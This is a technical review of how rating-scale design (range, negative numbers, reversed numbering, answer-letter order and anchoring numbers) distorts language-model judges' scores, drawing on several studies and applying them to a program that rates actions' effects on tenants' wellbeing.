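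Averaging printed scores from repeated runs also works when a service hides the probabilities, but it is less precise. For the repair with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average of ten runs would typically be off by about 0.2 points, and the average of a hundred by 0.06. The scores may also vary too little between runs to be informative. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma 3 rated 2,780 research articles from 1 to 4, and in one set of ratings it gave 95% of them a 3.

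The study found two ways to get more information out of the printed scores. When told it could use fractions, Gemma gave 14 to 18 different scores instead of two or three, and these generally agreed better with an expert's ranking. But prompts that worked well for Gemma tended to work badly for a small ChatGPT model. Averaging scores over differently worded versions of the same request worked well for all the models tested. It also guards against an unlucky choice of words, since Gemma's scores from prompts that meant the same thing had correlations with the expert's scores ranging from 0.18 to 0.28.

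## Experiments that change the range and the endpoint labels

The most direct evidence of scale artifacts comes from having a model rate the same cases on two scales that differ only in their range or their endpoint labels. To compare the two sets of scores, Jo and colleagues rescale each score r on a scale from a to b as

z = (r - a)/(b - a)

When ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a 3 on a scale from -5 to 5 both become 0.8. Among the sixteen scales, 40 pairs differ in only one feature: 24 in the number of points, 8 in whether the model may use decimals, and 8 in whether the scale includes negative numbers.

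Such a comparison can reveal an artifact, but finding out which scale gives the better scores also requires human ratings.

A change of scale can change individual scores without changing their average. Suppose a new range raises the score for an eviction by one point and lowers the score for a repair by one point. The two changes cancel, so the bias, which is the average signed difference, stays the same.

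### Ten models on four ranges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Another model, Grok 4.1, wrote 600 sentences that varied in sentiment and 600 that varied in toxicity. Paid participants rated the sentences from 1 to 7, and the average rating served as the standard. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and fifteen rated each toxicity sentence. The researchers set some sentences aside as prompt examples, which left 501 for sentiment and 521 for toxicity.

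The models rated these sentences on four scales: whole numbers from 1 to 7, from -3 to 3 and from 0 to 100, and decimals from 0 to 1. The prompts had three levels of detail. The shortest gave only the task and the scale, and the next added fuller instructions and three scored examples. The longest also explained individual values on the scale, set out a procedure to follow and gave more examples. With ten models, this made 120 combinations for each quality.

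The table shows averages over the models and prompts, in points on the 1–7 scale. Bias is given as an absolute value, and error is the average distance between a sentence's model rating and its human score.

| Scale | Sentiment, bias | Sentiment, error | Toxicity, bias | Toxicity, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| -3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
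| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

When only the scale changed, the bias typically moved by 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity. The largest shift was 0.93 points for toxicity, or 15.5% of the range, which is large for an average over 521 sentences. The error per sentence moved by an average of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.11 for toxicity.

The scale from -3 to 3 caused most of the shift in bias in the toxicity ratings. Without it, the typical shift falls from 0.19 to 0.07 and the largest from 0.93 to 0.29. On the remaining scales, the models' average scores are close to each other and to the human average.

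Changing the scale could change which model seemed best. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three most accurate raters of sentiment on the two seven-point scales, but ranked eighth to tenth on the 0 to 100 scale. A developer who tests models on one range may therefore choose a poor one for another range.

### Why negative numbers raised toxicity scores

If models treat 0 as "neutral", as Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect, they can rate a harmless sentence three points too high. About one such error in every ten sentences would produce the average bias of 0.31.

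The results fit the "neutral" explanation better than the idea that models avoid negative numbers in general, because 0 is the right score for a sentence with neutral sentiment. If models avoided negative numbers, they should also have rated negative sentences too favourably on the -3 to 3 scale, but for sentiment the average bias was the same as on the 1–7 scale.

More detailed prompts reduced the bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's figures imply that on the scale from -3 to 3, all ten models had a toxicity bias of more than 0.2 points with the shortest prompt, and nine still did when the prompt included three examples. With the longest prompt, only three did.

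Jo and colleagues, using different models and real online comments, also found that toxicity scores were especially sensitive to negative numbers. But rubrics did not make their scores more stable, possibly because the rubrics divided toxicity into several dimensions, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt explained what individual scores meant. That prompt also contained more examples and a procedure, so it is unclear which addition helped. Jo and colleagues ran their main tests at the lowest reasoning setting and found that more reasoning could reduce the shifts in the open models.

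People's ratings also change when a scale includes negative numbers. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) analysed a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed each person a ladder that ran from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top, numbered either 0 to 10 or -5 to 5. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose the midpoint or a lower number, compared with 13% on the -5 to 5 ladder. Converted to the same range, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3 respectively.

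The effect was larger when Schwarz and colleagues asked students how happy their childhood had been. The average was 6.2 on the scale from 0 to 10 and the equivalent of 8.1 on the scale from -5 to 5. Two randomly chosen groups can't have had such different childhoods, so the numbers on the scale must account for most of the gap.

Schwarz and colleagues argue that the numbers change what the endpoint labels mean. Next to a 0, "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success, but next to a -5 it suggests failure, which fewer people would report. Embarrassment about choosing a negative number seems a less likely explanation for the survey result, because the students answered anonymously and the numbers affected their ratings of their parents' lives as much as ratings of their own.

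A third experiment tested the change in meaning more directly. Twenty-two students read that someone had rated his satisfaction with his health at 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, or at the equivalent -4 on a scale from -5 to 5. They guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 1.0 visits for a rating of 1 and 2.2 visits for a rating of -4.

This explanation could also apply to the models' toxicity scores. When "not at all toxic" is the label for -3, it may suggest the opposite of toxicity, such as kindness, so 0 becomes the natural score for a merely harmless sentence. The experiments with models do not test this interpretation, but the scores moved in the direction it predicts.

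### Signed scales for wellbeing

Effects on wellbeing range from harm to benefit, so a scale with negative numbers should suit them better than it suits toxicity. On a scale from -5 to 5, the neutral point is 0, which matches the number's usual meaning, and the program can add ratings without first subtracting the neutral value.

The tenant scale from 0 to 10 has the opposite risk. If a model takes 0 to mean "no benefit", it may give a 0 to an action that changes nothing, and the program will count that as the worst possible harm. The label "makes her life much worse" should discourage this reading, but endpoint labels did not prevent the confusion over toxicity.

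A signed scale becomes risky when a program asks about harm alone. Suppose it asks how badly an action hurts the tenant, from -5 for no harm to 5 for extreme harm. A model could easily give replacing a light bulb a 0, which the program would treat as harm halfway up the scale. Schwarz and colleagues advise survey researchers to use negative numbers for a quantity that runs between two opposites and to start at 0 for the intensity of a single quality, and the same advice applies here.

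It is less clear which scale suits overall happiness. "Unhappy" can mean a lack of happiness or real misery, and the students' childhood ratings show how much the numbers can influence which meaning people choose. If a program combined happiness ratings from 0 to 10 with converted ratings from -5 to 5, this change in meaning could look like a difference between people.

None of these experiments had models rate the same effects on wellbeing with and without negative numbers. The sentiment results are the closest evidence, and they are reassuring about averages. But the average error per sentence was about 0.4 points on both seven-point scales, enough to reverse a close choice that affects only a few people.

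### Fine and coarse ranges

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ranges of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on all three. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included summaries, possibly toxic texts and decisions in moral dilemmas. The students waited about a week or more before rating the same material on another scale, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

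The study measures agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For n items and two sets of scores, it is

ICC = (I - E) / (I + E + (2/n)(R - E))

Here, I measures how much the items differ from each other, R measures how much the averages of the two sets of scores differ, and E measures the disagreement that remains. Suppose people give five items the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 has shifted every score, and one that gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 has compressed them. Both models' scores correlate perfectly with the human scores but have an ICC of 0.83.

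| Range | ICC, people and models | Average error, share of range | ICC, moral dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.891 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.843 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.857 |

The 0 to 5 range did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. But 0 to 100 did best for comparing the meaning of two sentences, and 0 to 10 did best for rating answers to open-ended requests. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

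The poor result for the 0–10 scale may come from the students' ratings rather than the models'. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the students agreed with each other least on that scale, while the models agreed with each other slightly more on it than on the other two scales. The drop was mostly among the six men, whose agreement fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale. Agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93.

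These findings seem to conflict with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's, where the finer scales did slightly better. Their average error per sentence, across sentiment and toxicity, was 0.44 points on the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, compared with 0.55 on the two seven-point scales. But the two studies tested different coarser scales, and the only range they share, 0 to 100, did well in both.

A major difference between the studies is how they handled fractions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* allowed them on every scale, so a rater could give a 3.7 out of 5. Its 0–5 scale was narrower than its other scales but not necessarily coarser. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the models give whole numbers on the seven-point scales and compared these ratings with human averages, which usually contain fractions.

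Rounding can explain most of the advantage of the finer scales in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results. The models' average error for sentiment was 0.32 points on the scale from 0 to 1. If those errors follow a bell curve, rounding every score to a whole number from 1 to 7 would raise the average to about 0.39, and the measured error on the 1–7 scale was 0.41. The same calculation for toxicity gives about 0.60, and the measured error was 0.61. The models may therefore have judged the sentences equally well on both scales and lost accuracy on the 1–7 scale only when they rounded.

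The human ratings used for comparison also differed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every model score with human ratings from 1 to 7, while the students rated everything again on each range. If people also rate differently when the range changes, a model could agree with them on a 0–10 scale but seem wrong after conversion to a 1–7 scale, or the other way round.

The choice of agreement measure probably explains little, because *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports the average error, which ranks the three ranges in the same order as the ICC. The material, models and prompts could matter more. Single sentences are easier to rate than summaries or long answers, and the six models there were older and answered without a reasoning step. Some of their prompts gave only the numbers at the ends of the scale, with no words to explain them.

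The material affects how stable a single model's scores are. When a model rated the same items on all three ranges, the ICC between its converted scores averaged 0.96 for moral dilemmas and 0.74 for answers to open-ended requests. Ratings of wellbeing could resemble either, because some events are simple, such as a broken boiler, while others, such as a job offer in another city, involve several gains and losses to weigh.

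For a wellbeing program, these results support allowing decimals or many whole numbers to avoid needless rounding. They do not show that 0 to 5 is better than 0 to 100. Averaging over several ranges does little to reduce bias. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged each model's toxicity scores over the three scales without negative numbers, the bias fell by 4.6%.

### Shifted ranges and contrastive decoding

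*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) avoids the problem of rounding by using four ranges that each have five whole numbers (0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7). A rater that understands the scale should add one to every score when the range moves up by one, so its ranking of the cases should not change.

Fujinuma had small Llama and Qwen models rate the coherence of news article summaries, then compared their rankings with human ones. The rank correlation for Llama 3.1-8B was 0.38 on the range from 0 to 4, 0.31 on 1 to 5, 0.26 on 2 to 6 and 0.43 on 3 to 7. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was highest on 1 to 5, at 0.47, and lowest on 2 to 6, at 0.31. Shifting the numbers alone therefore changed how the models ranked the summaries.

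Models from the same family often favoured the same number. On the range from 2 to 6, the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters mostly gave a 4, the midpoint, while the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters mostly gave a 2, the minimum. A general preference for the middle would not explain both results.

Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family as a guide to the larger model's number preferences. For each possible score, the software calculates

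log p_main - λ log p_assistant

where p_main is the larger model's probability for the score, p_assistant is the smaller model's, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the smaller model shares the preference for a number but knows less about the quality of summaries, the subtraction removes more of the bias than of the judgement.

Suppose the larger model gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and the smaller model gives them 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.47, 0.29 and 0.23. The output changes from 4 to 3 because the smaller model's strong preference for 4 counts against that score. The random-number correction by Asato and colleagues works in much the same way, but it measures the bias without giving the model a case to rate.

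The remedy helped most on the ranges where a model did badly.

| Range | Qwen2.5-14B alone | With a 3B assistant | Llama 3.1-8B alone | With a 1B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

For Qwen, the average improved by 11.7%. Choosing the 1–5 range would have given most of this gain without a second model, since Qwen alone reached 0.47 there. For Llama, the best result in the table is still the model alone on the 3–7 range.

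The correction can also make ratings worse. When Fujinuma used a 7-billion-parameter assistant for Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation on the 1–5 range fell from 0.47 to 0.28, probably because the larger assistant also recognised good summaries, so the subtraction penalised correct scores. Fujinuma chose the strength of the correction for each model and range using human ratings of a tenth of the articles.

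This method would be hard to use with most commercial models because it requires the probabilities from two models of the same family. The experiments covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and in the Qwen family the preference for one score weakened as the models got larger. Fujinuma tested only the correlation with human scores, not the spacing of the corrected scores.

### Changes to the endpoint wording alone

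No published experiment appears to have had a language model rate the same effects on wellbeing with only the endpoint wording changed, for example from "very bad" to "worst imaginable". The closest experiment with models is Rilke and Sliwka's, which replaced ordinary performance labels with 20% bands, but this changed both every label on the scale and the standard of comparison.

Research on people gives mixed evidence about the wording of endpoint labels. Schwarz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the labels changed the distribution of answers, but in their own experiment with students, the numbers had about the same effect whether the low end was "unhappy" or "not so happy".

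*The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes a 1993 experiment by O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues that varied the endpoint labels and the numbers separately. The high end was always labelled "given much more power", while the low end was labelled either "not given any more power" or "given much less power". The numbers ran from 0 to 10 or from -5 to 5. With the "much less power" label, about 10% more people chose the midpoint and about 6% fewer chose the lowest score, whichever numbers they saw. The numbers made almost no difference. Clear wording may therefore matter more than negative numbers in some surveys, although answers about success and childhood happiness depended strongly on the numbers.

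On a wellbeing scale, making one endpoint label more extreme than the other can make gains and losses incomparable. Suppose 0 means "the worst thing that could happen to her", 5 means no effect and 10 means "makes her life noticeably better". An eviction might reasonably get a 2 and a freshly painted flat an 8. A program that subtracts 5 from each rating would count these as a loss of 3 and a gain of 3, as if painting one flat made up for evicting someone from another. Both ratings fit the labels, but one point of harm stands for much more wellbeing than one point of benefit.

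A researcher could test the wording by changing only the label for harm. Scores for harmful actions should then change, though by how much is debatable. Scores for beneficial actions should stay the same, because the neutral point and the label for benefit, which define that half of the scale, have not changed. If the rating for repairing the heating fell from 9 to 8, that would be evidence of an artifact, even without agreement on how bad the worst imaginable harm is.

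## Experiments that reverse the numbers or swap the answer letters

Reversing the numbers or swapping the answer letters mostly avoids changing what a rating means, because the descriptions of the answers stay the same. A new range or endpoint label can change the meaning, as when negative numbers made "not at all successful" suggest failure. A model that judges that a heating repair makes the tenant's life much better should choose that description whether the number beside it is 10 or 0, and whether it comes first as answer A or last as answer E. If the choice changes more than it does between identical runs, the number, letter or position must have influenced it.

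This test needs no human ratings, but it can detect only inconsistency. For example, a model that rated every eviction and every repair as "no effect" would pass.

### Reversing a five-point scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate summaries and chatbot responses on ordinary and reversed scales. (The study is separate from *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, whose first two authors have the same surnames.) On most of the material, 5 meant excellent in the ordinary prompt, while 1 meant excellent in the reversed one. The criteria did not change. The researchers converted the reversed scores back with

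converted score = 6 - reversed score

so that a 2 on the reversed scale counts as a 4.

Models sometimes give different scores to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the ordinary prompt twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs - agreement between an ordinary and a converted run

Gemma-4-31B scored a set of 1,600 summaries twice on the ordinary scale and gave the same score 97.7% of the time. When the scale was reversed, its converted scores matched the ordinary ones only 80.8% of the time, a deficit of 16.9 percentage points. The match rate after reversal was similar for gpt-5.4, at 81.9%, but that model repeated its own ordinary scores only 86.2% of the time, so its deficit was about 4 points. Without the second ordinary run, the two models would have looked about equally sensitive to the direction of the scale.

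Kim and colleagues treated a deficit of more than 2 points as meaningful. Of the 35 combinations of seven models and five benchmarks, 30 exceeded this threshold. Larger models were not reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks.

The deficit is based only on exact matches, so a one-point change in a score on reversal raises it as much as a four-point change. It also doesn't show whether scores went up or down. Anyone using a program to add up ratings needs both the size and direction of the changes to know how far the totals could be wrong.

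The effect depended on what the models were judging. For six of the seven models, the deficit on summaries was smallest for factual consistency, which a model can check against the source text, and largest for coherence or relevance. On another benchmark, questions about other people's thoughts and feelings were among the three most affected categories for six models. Kim and colleagues suggest that judgements are more stable when a model can check them against a text. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety ratings were also badly affected despite fairly explicit criteria. If they are right, wellbeing ratings are probably among the more sensitive, because no text states how much a warm flat, for example, benefits a tenant.

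A model may rate well on the ordinary scale but make mistakes on the reversed one because high numbers usually mean good things. A deficit on the reversed scale therefore does not prove that the ordinary scores are distorted. Consistent with this explanation, gpt-4o-mini repeated its scores on summaries 90.2% of the time on the ordinary scale and 86.6% on the reversed one. But its scores on the two scales matched only 65.0% of the time, so the reversed scale's lower consistency explains little of the mismatch.

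### Averaging both directions

Kim and colleagues also averaged each ordinary score with the converted score from the reversed scale, which should cancel some errors. Suppose a response deserves a score of q, and a model's numbers are always too high by b, whichever direction the scale runs. The ordinary score is q + b. The reversed score should be 6 - q but comes out as 6 - q + b, which converts to q - b. The average of the two scores is q.

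Averaging ratings from the original and reversed scales does not correct compression, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. On a five-point scale, a model with this tendency might give a 4 to a response that deserves a 5. On the reversed scale, the same response deserves a 1 and gets a 2, which converts to 4 again. Averaging also can't correct a model that is too lenient about the response itself, because the model would rate the response too favorably on both scales.

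On the two benchmarks with graded human ratings, averaging raised the correlation with those ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though usually by only 0.01 or 0.02. On the three benchmarks where the models identified the better of two responses, averaging raised accuracy in 17 of 21 comparisons. These gains may not be due to reversing the scale, because the average used two scores where the ordinary method used one, and a second score can reduce random error whichever way its scale runs.

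The researchers therefore compared three ways of using two runs on each response: two ordinary scores, two reversed scores, or one of each. They tested four open models on all five benchmarks, and the mixed pair did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 comparisons. With Gemma on a benchmark of helpfulness and safety, the mixed pair was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Most of that gain came from using the reversed scale rather than from combining the two scales, which also counts against the idea that reversed scores are just ordinary scores with extra errors.

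A wellbeing program can run the scale in both directions to detect unreliable ratings. If a repair scores 8 on the tenant scale and 4 when the numbers are reversed and the result is converted back, the average of 6 is hardly more trustworthy than either score, and the program should not use it to settle a close choice.

### Reversing the statement instead of the numbers

Psychologists have long used a related check that reverses the statement instead of the numbers. A questionnaire about anxiety might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both.

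Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into a calculation. If F is the average score on ordinary statements, R the average on reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

content = m + (F - R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 - m

For wellbeing, the two statements could be "the repair makes the tenant better off" and "the repair makes the tenant worse off", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If a model gives the first a 5 and the second a 3, the content is 4 and the bias is 1.

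Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. People who scored high on the ordinary statements for a trait tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations from -0.69 to -0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Five models gave the same number to every statement.

On this measure, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Bias can account for this much of the differences without making up most of any one score. If the models all have much the same "personality", even a modest bias will account for most of the differences that remain. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias equalled an individual person's on two traits and was roughly double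 that on two others.

The formulas assume that the bias is the same for both kinds of statement, which may not hold. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as simulated survey respondents, several models agreed with reversed statements more than people did, while their answers to ordinary statements were closer to the human ones. The study attributes this to misreading of reversed and negated wording. A model that treats the repair as a clear benefit should give the two wellbeing statements a 5 and a 1. If it misreads "worse off" and gives a 3, the formulas give a content of 4 and a general bias of 1, when the true values are 5 and 0. Reversing the numbers avoids this error because the descriptions keep their wording.

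### The pull of the letter A

Many survey prompts ask for a letter instead of a number. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability of every answer letter, then reordered the answers and asked again.

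A model that responded only to the content would choose A equally often as every other letter once the answers had appeared in all possible orders. The researchers measured the pull of A as

A-bias = P(A) - 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of A over the orders and k is the number of answers. A two-answer question on which A gets 0.8 has an A-bias of 0.3. All the models showed substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer showed the most.

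In that test A always came first, so the preference could have been for the letter or the position. A second experiment, with five families of models, assigned the letters and the positions separately, so that the first answer might be B and the second A. The preference for A was generally stronger than the preference for the first position, particularly in small models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models tend to choose A because it is also a common first word of English sentences. To test this, they replaced the letter B with I, which is an even more common first word. Small models then tended to choose I, which supports the explanation because the answers themselves had not changed. They also tried letters that are about equally common in written English, such as R, S and N. This somewhat reduced the models' bias toward particular letters but considerably increased their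 bias toward particular positions, so the prompt was still not neutral.

Averaging over the answer orders removed the apparent differences between the base models, which had not had instruction or preference tuning. Their averaged answers were close to an even split on every question. For example, they were about half yes and half no on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, though few Americans would say yes. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not reliably closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest to the census, was closer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

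An even split after averaging over both answer orders has two possible causes. The model may assign equal probability to both answers in every order, or it may always choose the letter A, which labels each answer half the time. Neither pattern reflects a judgement about the question.

### Reversed answers, missing midpoints and typos

Answer order also affects people, who tend to favour answers near the top of a list in written surveys. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine models did the same. The models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. They answered opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 50 times each.

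Reversing the answers significantly changed the responses of seven models. The three base Llama 2 models shifted in the same direction as humans, but four of the tuned models shifted in the opposite direction. A correction based on human surveys would therefore have made some models' answers worse.

The models behaved more like people when the midpoint was removed. People who would have chosen the middle answer tend to move to the mild answers on either side, and six of the nine models did the same. In a lettered wellbeing question, the middle answer is usually "no effect". Without it, a model has to rate even an unaffected bystander as slightly better or slightly worse off, which adds a false gain or loss to the total.

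Tjuatja and colleagues also tested changes that people can easily read past, such as typing errors and words with their inner letters scrambled. Every model changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of these. On the questions used to test answer order, GPT-3.5 Turbo was significantly affected by scrambled letters but not by reversing the answers. When a model is sensitive to such harmless changes, an order effect may reflect that general sensitivity rather than a preference for the first or last answer. Researchers could check this by comparing the order effect with the shift caused by changing a few harmless letters.

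### Letter or position in newer models

Later work disagrees about whether letters or positions matter more. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), reviews the dispute. The main evidence that letters dominate comes from a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which measured how much a model's accuracy depended on which letter labelled the correct answer. Removing the letters from a multiple-choice test reduced this variation from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for a small Falcon model, while moving the letters to different positions had little effect. The models also differed in the letter they chose most often, which was A for Llama-30B and C for GPT-3.5.

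*GYROval* always showed its twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two answers to a scenario in the same order, so its results cannot settle whether order affected their choices. In the 141 scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify which answer counted toward the value they were measuring, that answer came second 129 times. A model that preferred the second answer, whatever it said, would therefore seem to hold those values. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but the records do not include its size, models or results.

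*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) provides better evidence on recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-5-mini. It studies how models change their verdicts under pressure from users. Changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference, and the models favoured the verdict listed first by only 2.1 percentage points. In 83% of question-model combinations, the answer was the same in all 33 runs, including 12 in which the order of the verdicts changed.

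The order effect is small on average, but larger for some forms of the question. In follow-up questions, gpt-5-mini's answers shifted 15.8 points toward the first-listed verdict when it restated its view freely, but 12.9 points toward the last-listed verdict when it had to choose between two verdicts. A wellbeing program that changes the form of its question would need to test for order effects again.

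A small average effect can hide many changed answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the answer "unknown" through three positions. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time otherwise. Using one fixed order would have misstated the overall share by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of individual questions switched between "unknown" and another answer when the position changed. Those switches largely cancel out in a survey average, but a single one could decide the result in a choice about three tenants.

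Small models can still show large effects on rating scales. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the answers to survey questions changed Phi-3-mini's average response by about a fifth of the range. A shift of that size on the tenant scale would be 2 points, the difference between no effect and a substantial benefit. The researchers then used the reversed order for half of their samples.

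### Randomizing and averaging the order

Suppose a model must choose whether a heating repair makes the tenant worse off, has no effect on her or makes her better off, and a program scores these answers as 0, 5 and 10. Rotating the answers puts each one at A, B and C once. The table compares three invented models. The first responds mostly to the content but gives A twice the weight it should have. Without that bias, its probabilities would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, giving a weighted score of 7.5.

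| Order of the answers A, B, C | Mild pull toward A | Always answers A | Always answers "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, no effect, better | 6.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Better, worse, no effect | 8.4 | 10 | 5 |
| No effect, better, worse | 6.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 7.4 | 5 | 5 |

For the first model, averaging gives a result within about 0.1 points of the correct score, whereas a single order could have been off by 0.9. For the second model, the average of 5 contains no information about the repair, though it could be mistaken for a judgement that the repair does nothing. The third model gives the same wrong score in both orders. The last two models can't be distinguished from their averages alone, so a program should also record how much the score changed between orders.

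Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate these problems in a study of 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They measure how unevenly a model uses the letters by the standard deviation of each letter's share of the answers. If every answer has appeared equally often in every position, then

unevenness over all questions = flip rate × unevenness over flipped questions

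The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes with the order of the options. Questions without a flip add equally to every letter's share, so they cannot make the shares uneven. A model that flips on 40% of questions, with an unevenness of 0.1 among those questions, has an overall unevenness of 0.04. So does a model that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 0.4. The two models might distort a total over thousands of people by similar amounts, but the first is more likely to get a choice about three tenants wrong.

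The two common remedies affect different parts of this product. One estimates a model's bias toward each letter and divides the probabilities by that estimate, much as the random-number correction does for scores. The other asks each question twice, with the answers in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each answer, and picks the answer with the largest product. Both roughly halved the variation in accuracy between letters, but the first removed hardly any flips and the second removed about a third.

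Some of the flips disappeared because the model gave the same wrong answer in every order. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy alongside both factors. They also found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading answers had similar probabilities. A flip between "no effect" and "slightly better" may thus mean that the case is borderline for the model, and averaging the two can give a reasonable estimate.

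When a wellbeing question lists five answers from "much worse" to "much better", reversing the order leaves "no effect" in the middle at C. If a model favours C, both orders overstate how often actions change nothing. Full rotation moves every answer through every position, but it also produces odd lists that could cause confusion, such as one that starts at "slightly better" and ends at "no effect". A researcher could instead keep the answers in their natural order and change only the letters, which would correct for a preference for the letter C but not for the middle position.

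Rotation also requires five runs per person for a question with five answers. Drawing a random order for each person requires only one. The model's bias toward particular letters then becomes mostly random error, which tends to cancel over a thousand residents but not over three. According to Didenko and colleagues, changing the order is the only practical correction for commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable to users. In the experiments they review, telling a model that the order was random did not remove the bias.

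They also describe an experiment that compared changing the order of the responses with repeating the same order at equal cost. Changing the order raised GPT-4's agreement with human judgements from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. The benefit was clearer than the one Kim and colleagues found for reversing the numbers, perhaps because the models compared two responses side by side, where position has more influence.

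A program still has to convert the letters into numbers before adding them. The programmer chose the values 0, 5 and 10 in the table, and reordering the answers can't show whether those values match the sizes of the gains and losses.

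## Experiments that place other numbers in the prompt

Many rating prompts contain numbers that do not belong to the scale, such as a rent, an earlier rating or the score of an example. Any of these can become an anchor, a number that shifts the model's score toward or away from it. The idea comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In an experiment they published in 1974, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

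The number on a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations, so the difference in estimates is an error. An earlier score for the same case may contain information, since a rater who learns that a colleague gave a text a 2 has some reason to look for faults. An example score is supposed to change the ratings because it shows how to use the scale. A shift after either kind of score is an artifact only to the extent that it exceeds what the information justifies.

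To measure that excess, a researcher needs a control in which the same number appears without the information. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designed such a control for questions with a numerical answer. A model answers each question with no added number, then after a number from a random generator, and then after the same number from a "reliable reference source". The high number is 1.5 times the true answer, and the low one is the true answer divided by 1.5. The influence of the numbers is

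index = (ln estimate after high - ln estimate after low) / (ln high number - ln low number)

An index of 0 means the number made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did. The index for the reliable source minus the index for the random generator shows how well the model distinguishes information from noise. A wellbeing program could run the same check by presenting an earlier score once as an expert's rating and once as a random draw.

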